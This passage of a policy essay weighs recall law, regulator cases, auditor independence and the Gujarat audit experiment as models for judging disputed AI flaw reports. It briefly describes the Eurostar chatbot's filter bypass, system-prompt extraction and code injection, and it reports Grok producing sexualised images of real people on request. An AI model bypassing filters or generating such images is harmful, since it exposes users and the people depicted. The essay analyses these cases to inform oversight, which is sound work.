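Under 49 U.S.C. 30118, a maker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety must notify the agency and the owners, then fix the defect free of charge. On its own, this rule would let a company avoid these duties by never deciding whether a defect is related to safety. In a 1983 case against General Motors, a federal court limited this loophole by holding that the duty also applies when the maker should have recognised the defect.

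If the maker still finds no defect, the agency has a separate route:

1. Anyone can petition NHTSA to act. It has 120 days to grant or deny the petition, and must publish its reasons if it refuses.
2. NHTSA investigates. It can test vehicles and demand the maker's records.
3. If it makes an initial decision that there is a safety defect, it must notify the maker immediately, as the official text on GovInfo requires. It also sends the information behind the decision and publishes a notice.
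4. The maker, and any other interested person, can present evidence and arguments.
5. If NHTSA's final decision is that the defect exists, it orders the maker to notify owners and provide a remedy.

The maker can contest the order in court. While the case continues, NHTSA can require the maker to send owners a provisional notice. Under section 30121, the notice must state that the government has found a defect and that the maker is contesting the decision. This resembles the "disputed" tag in the CVE catalogue, except that the notice is sent to the people driving the cars.

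A maker also can't defend itself by showing that the car works as designed. The statute defines vehicle safety as protection from unreasonable risks from a vehicle's "design, construction, or performance", so a deliberate design choice can be a defect.

The agency also supervises the repair. The maker must tell owners when the remedy will be available, and the government may reject the date, according to OpenJurist's *49 USC 30119*. The maker must then report on the recall quarterly for two years and annually for another three, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §30118*. AI developers have no comparable general duty after they accept a report.

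| Law | What triggers the developer's report | Who outside can raise a problem | Who can order a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious harm that the system probably caused | Anyone | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | A serious incident | Companies that build on the model, and a scientific panel | European Commission |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | Anyone | National authorities, mainly from December 2027 |
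| California SB 53 | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe | Anyone | Nobody under this law |
| US vehicle safety law | The maker's own finding of a safety defect | Anyone | NHTSA, after its own finding |

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after a series of crashes into emergency vehicles stopped at the roadside. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which someone alleged that Autopilot was in use.

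Tesla told drivers to stay attentive, so it could blame a crash on a driver who had looked away. NHTSA thought drivers would predictably come to rely on the system too much, and that Tesla should have designed for this. Many disputes over AI agents are about much the same thing. Anthropic takes a position similar to Tesla's when it makes users responsible for the consequences of letting Claude Code edit files automatically.

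In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, nearly all it had sold in the United States. It conceded in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. It also stated that it disagreed with the federal safety regulator's analysis and was recalling the vehicles to resolve the investigation.

NHTSA therefore never had to issue an order, or even an initial decision. Tesla knew that the agency could order a recall and that a fight would be public and slow. The remedy was also cheap. It was a software update that added more prominent warnings, extra checks on driver attention, and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. If the repair had required new hardware in two million cars, Tesla might well have gone to court.

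Tesla gave way on the recall, but NHTSA still questioned whether the repair was good enough. The agency closed its investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. It immediately opened an inquiry into the recall itself, because updated cars were still crashing and its own tests had raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The following month, the agency told Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes involving updated cars.

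A company that doesn't believe it has a defect may not be the best one to design the fix, but NHTSA had no practical alternative because only Tesla could rewrite its own software. The agency could still keep checking after Tesla announced a fix, a power that a CVE record or a panel's ruling would not have given it.

The vehicle regulation model would be harder to apply to chatbots. Crashes leave wreckage, police reports and insurance claims, so NHTSA had hundreds of cases that Tesla could not hide. If the email assistant forwards a message to a thief, the owner may never find out, so a regulator for AI would depend much more on the developer's records.

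### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them look undressed or sexualised. Grok posted the results publicly. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites estimates from The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

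X first placed the responsibility on users, without calling Grok's behaviour either intended or a bug. Its safety account announced that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reproduces the statement). The year before, xAI had instead blamed Grok's remarks about South Africa on an unauthorised modification by one person.

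On 14 January, Elon Musk came closer to calling it a bug. He wrote on X that "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts might sometimes do something unexpected, and that "we fix the bug immediately" when that happens. Hacking may explain some of the images, but it is a poor explanation for 200,000 a day, since users seem to have obtained most of them by asking.

The company's actions also do not fit well with the idea that this was a bug. X first restricted the tool to paying subscribers, and changed course under pressure from European regulators, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. A company that thinks a function is broken does not usually keep it available to paying customers, though X may have wanted users it could identify by name and card number. In mid-January X announced that it would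 stop all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

Several authorities had become involved by then:

| Authority | Law or power | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | National powers to block online services | Blocked Grok in January and restored it after xAI promised safeguards |
| Ofcom, the UK's media regulator | Online Safety Act | Opened an investigation in January, which reached the decision stage in October |
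| California's attorney general | State law | Opened an investigation and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened formal proceedings on 26 January |

The European case shows most clearly why the label made little difference. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, a very large platform must assess and reduce the risks of its service. It must also assess them again before it introduces a function likely to have a critical effect on them. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists these duties as the subject of the investigation. When the case was announced, a senior official told reporters that the Commission believed X had not done this new assessment before adding Grok's functions in Europe.

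If that is right, X broke the rule whether or not it wanted Grok to undress people. An assessment might have caught a bug, and it would have made X consider who might be hurt by a deliberate decision to allow "spicy" content. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its annual turnover for an intentional or negligent infringement, so X's intentions might affect the size of a fine but would not excuse the infringement.

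Ofcom is also examining whether X did enough to protect people in Britain from illegal content, a failure for which it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In October it narrowed the case to X's handling of illegal content and complaints, after X changed its systems to block pornography for users who had not verified their age. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports these developments and cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok kept producing sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented.

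Regulators obtained real changes within weeks, mostly through threats, public criticism and blocking, but the changes were incomplete. Nine months after opening its investigation, Ofcom had still not ruled on whether X broke the law. IT-Online notes that someone whose picture Grok had altered could complain to the national Digital Services Coordinator in their EU country. The complaint could add evidence to a case, but it would not get the person a quick decision about their own picture.

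### What the White House auditors will examine

The US federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: maintaining internal controls, having an internal team check them, hiring an outside auditor or evaluator, and having an independent board committee oversee the results (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

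According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the auditors will assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what they are intended to do. If the maker of the email assistant builds a filter to catch 60% of hidden instructions, an auditor who finds that it does so can truthfully report that it is operating as intended, although 40% of the attacks get through. The accord does not require the auditor to judge whether 60% is good enough.

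The accord also doesn't mention how companies classify the flaws that outsiders report. An auditor could re-review rejected reports blind, but only if the company volunteered its triage process as one of the controls to be examined. One passage does address model behaviour directly. In it, the companies promise that their models will not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways", which again makes the developer's intention the standard.

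Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells assessments of this kind. She writes that if an evaluator found a serious vulnerability and the developer disputed it, the evaluator should report the risk clearly, but the developer would decide whether more testing, a correction or a limit on the model's release was warranted (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). The accord also leaves the auditors' qualifications and independence undefined. An auditor could therefore contradict a developer in front of its board, which may have some influence, but could not overrule the developer.

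The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

### Where a regulator's power runs out

Trump gave one reason for relying on the companies when he told reporters that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into these models because they are so complex (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). This is a real difficulty when a regulator has to explain why a model did something or choose the best repair, but it matters much less when the question is whether people suffered harm. Anyone could see what was in Grok's pictures without understanding its weights, and NHTSA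 could count crashes without reading all of Tesla's code. Duties based on harm therefore suit regulators who know less than the developer, although a complaint about subtle bias would still require data and statisticians.

Slowness is a more serious weakness. At the rate Grok was producing images in early January, it would have produced another three million during the AI Act's ordinary 15-day reporting period. NHTSA's investigation took 28 months to produce the Autopilot recall. The Commission began examining other features of X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. The countries that blocked Grok acted within days, but they cut off every user, including those using it for harmless purposes. A narrower emergency order would be better for a behaviour that is spreading quickly,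 and the Digital Services Act allows the Commission to impose interim measures.

Regulators can face political pressure from governments at home and abroad. In February 2025, while Musk was leading the Trump administration's cost-cutting campaign, NHTSA lost about 4% of its staff, including members of its small team on automated driving. There is no public evidence that this changed a decision about Tesla, but it left fewer people to make such decisions. In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined X, the American government barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped create the Digital Services Act. The Commission still opened the Grok case a month later, but officials considering a large fine will know that Washington may retaliate. Pressure can also push a regulator to act too harshly, particularly against a chatbot that has embarrassed a minister.

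A more ordinary limit on regulators is jurisdiction. The European and British cases concern Grok largely because it was part of X, a social network that existing laws covered. In February 2026 Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app, because of how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. It did have power over X, where the same model could produce the same picture.

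A national ruling may also have an effect only in that country. When X announced its new restrictions in January, it said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where this is illegal, so X could still decide for itself elsewhere.

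## Would an outside judge be any less biased?

Any outside judge would have interests of their own. Reporters have the most obvious ones. If the person who reported the email assistant could rule on the report, they would be deciding whether they had earned a bounty. Many also want credit, because a well-known discovery helps a security researcher find work. Security companies have products to sell. OX Security and PromptArmor both publicised weaknesses that their own services guard against.

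None of this makes a report false, but it can affect how a reporter describes a problem, because minor findings rarely win customers.

### The Eurostar chatbot

Pen Test Partners, a British company that tests computer security, published four findings about the train operator Eurostar's customer service chatbot on 22 December 2025, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. The chatbot's filter checked only the latest message, so a user could put a forbidden request in an earlier one. Users could also get the chatbot to reveal its system prompt and to write web code that then ran in the chat window. The server accepted made-up conversation IDs, such as "hello".

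The company's staff found the problems without being hired to look for them. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), they said Eurostar did not answer their first report, in June, and later suggested that their conduct could amount to blackmail. They also argued that the weaknesses would matter more if Eurostar gave the chatbot more to do.

According to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar replied that the chatbot was not connected to customers' accounts, which required a login. It said customer data was never at risk and that it had since dealt with the flaws.

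Eurostar has the better argument about the immediate danger. Someone who got past the filter could make the chatbot say odd things but could not reach anybody's booking. The web code ran only in the browser of the person who requested it. Bounty programmes usually reject reports of such problems unless they can spread to other users. This one might have spread if an attacker could use an invented identifier to plant code in a stranger's conversation. Pen Test Partners didn't test this because Eurostar's disclosure policy didn't allow it.

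So Pen Test Partners could not prove the most serious possibility, and the public had only Eurostar's word that there was no danger. Pen Test Partners sells this kind of testing and gained publicity from the story, while Eurostar wanted to reassure its passengers. Journalists also had a reason to make the story dramatic. City AM reported in its headline that the chatbot left customers exposed, while TechRadar's headline was more careful: *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*. A neutral engineer with a test copy of the chatbot could probably have settled the matter in a day or two.

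### Judges who depend on the developer

A bounty platform might supply an engineer to act as the outside judge, but developers are its customers. The platform also needs skilled researchers to report flaws, and would lose them if its mediators always sided with the developer. Still, losing a large customer hurts a platform much more than losing one annoyed researcher.

Professional auditors have a similar problem, because they usually want the client to hire them again. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of two credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. One charged the companies it rated and the other charged investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

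An auditor also has a reputation to protect, since a report from someone known to approve everything is of little use. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors known for accuracy can charge more. The researchers ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, to find out how much the method of hiring and paying auditors matters.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air and water. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

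Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator and studied all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. In 2009 and 2010, 240 plants kept the old system. The other 233, chosen at random, had new rules:

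- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched these repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

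Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare what auditors had reported with what was really coming out of the pipes and chimneys in both groups:

| | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that the engineers found there | 19% | 14% |
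| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59% did.

The new rules greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it, as the remaining gap between 39% and 14% shows. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms audited plants in both groups. These firms reported legal readings about 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

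About six months after the last audit, the researchers measured pollution again. Plants under the new rules polluted less on average, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had reason to think the high readings were genuine.

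Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It warned a plant of closure or had its power cut off in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits apparently changed a plant's behaviour only when bad results were likely to be punished.

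The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform costs about $1,300 per plant and brings benefits of $7,300. Vermeule wants anyone who proposes to remove a conflict of interest to make this kind of comparison.

The experiment can't show how much each new rule contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't test it separately in a randomized comparison. The study also covered only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer.

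### Would the same rules work for AI?

Gujarat's old system already had qualified auditors, limits on how long they could serve a client and severe penalties on paper. These safeguards did little while the factories chose and paid the auditors. The auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire under the White House accord will be in much the same position, since the companies will choose and presumably pay them. Large audit firms have more reputation to lose than a small firm in Gujarat, so their audits may be less distorted, but there is no reason to expect the distortion to disappear.

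A judgement is harder to check when there is nothing to measure. Gujarat's legal limit for soot and dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second engineer could repeat the reading. A promise that at most 1% of an assistant's summaries will contain false statements can be checked in a similar way, provided the developer keeps a copy of the disputed version. But there is no comparable measurement of whether a chatbot is too flattering, so a second reviewer who disagrees with the first has not shown that the first was wrong.

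Having two reviewers judge the same disputes can still reveal bias if someone checks which side each reviewer favours when they disagree. Suppose two honest reviewers each judge the same 100 disputes, each find for the reporter in 50, and disagree about 30. On average, the first would side with the developer in 15 of those 30 and with the reporter in the other 15. Now suppose the first reviewer wants the developer's business and switches ten of their 50 rulings for the reporter, chosen at random. The expected number of disagreements would rise only from 30 to 34, too small a change to notice, but the first reviewer would now side with the developer in 22 of them and with the reporter in 12. A split that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight, so the check would need several hundred cases to be convincing.

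The accuracy bonus would be riskier to copy. A reviewer who earned more for agreeing with a colleague would try to guess the colleague's opinion, and would earn less for judgements that were unusual but correct. Paying bonuses only for factual work, such as counting failures correctly, would be safer.

Randomly assigning auditors would also be harder for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but few organisations can examine the most advanced AI systems, and each would need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client takes a lot of work.

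### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, depends on developers for access more than for money. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took no payment for its recent work at Anthropic, only free use of the company's models. But it could not have done the work without Anthropic's permission. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR was not a real check on the company because Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges also noted that METR discloses strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies.

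Even so, METR publicly contradicted Anthropic. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. After reading both versions, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

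The same day, 5 November, METR published a separate estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

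That worry is legitimate. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. These terms were better than those of a review published in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed that review entirely, although it removed nothing.

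The case suggests that an evaluator can depend on a developer and still criticise it. METR had also criticised Anthropic in May, when it found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). But the November disagreement was a fairly weak test, because Anthropic's chief executive had already warned publicly that AI was speeding up AI development, and one of its co-founders said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A finding that a product leaks private messages would be less welcome. Outsiders also can't see any criticism that a dependent evaluator decides not to make. METR may also have an interest in reporting problems, because it aims to inform the public about AI's risks, and alarming findings attract more attention than reassuring ones.

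### Designing a less biased judge

Neither the developer nor the reporter should appoint the judge. The DEF CON organisers were able to take most of their judges from the developer's side partly because the developer had little to lose. For commercial products, a body in which developers, researchers and users all had a say could keep a list of qualified people. It could draw names at random for each case, leaving out anyone who had recently worked for either side or a competitor.

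The money could come from a common fund to which developers contribute according to their size. Gujarat's flat fee would need to change, because the law fixed the number of audits there, whereas the number of appeals depends partly on how often reporters win. Judges paid per case would have a reason to be generous to reporters, since that would bring in more work. A salary or a fixed yearly payment would avoid this.

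A second group of judges should then re-examine a random share of the decisions, perhaps 20% as in Gujarat, without knowing the original result. They would need the same evidence, so the first judges must have obtained it. If the email assistant's developer refused to hand over its failure rates, the judges could assume that those rates supported the reporter. The developer should not be able to end the judges' access mid-case. Unless the developer agrees to these terms, the remaining option is legal compulsion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena the material Anthropic withheld from METR's readers.

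The judges should publish their reasons and keep facts apart from opinions. They might write that the hidden text worked in 40 of 100 attempts, that the developer had promised to protect private messages, and that in their view a 40% failure rate breaks this promise. A reader who disagreed could then see which of these claims they disputed. If the judges had to leave out evidence, they should at least describe what kind it was and how much it affected the ruling, as METR did.

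Finally, appeals need to cost something, or people will send in worthless ones. Suppose a winning appeal brings a $2,000 bounty and a worthless one has a 2% chance of winning. If appeals are free, a worthless one earns its sender $40 on average, which may be enough to motivate people who can have an AI tool write it. If the sender had to pay a $100 deposit and lost it whenever the judges found the appeal baseless, the same appeal would lose $58 on average. A reporter with a 60% chance of winning would still expect to gain at least $1,160.

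But someone complaining about bias or false information often has no bounty to win, and $100 is a lot for some people. The judges could waive the deposit for a person's first appeal and for anyone whose earlier appeals had merit. Developers should face a similar cost for bad rejections. If the judges often overturned a developer's decisions, that developer could pay more into the common fund the following year, which would give it a reason to get the first decision right.
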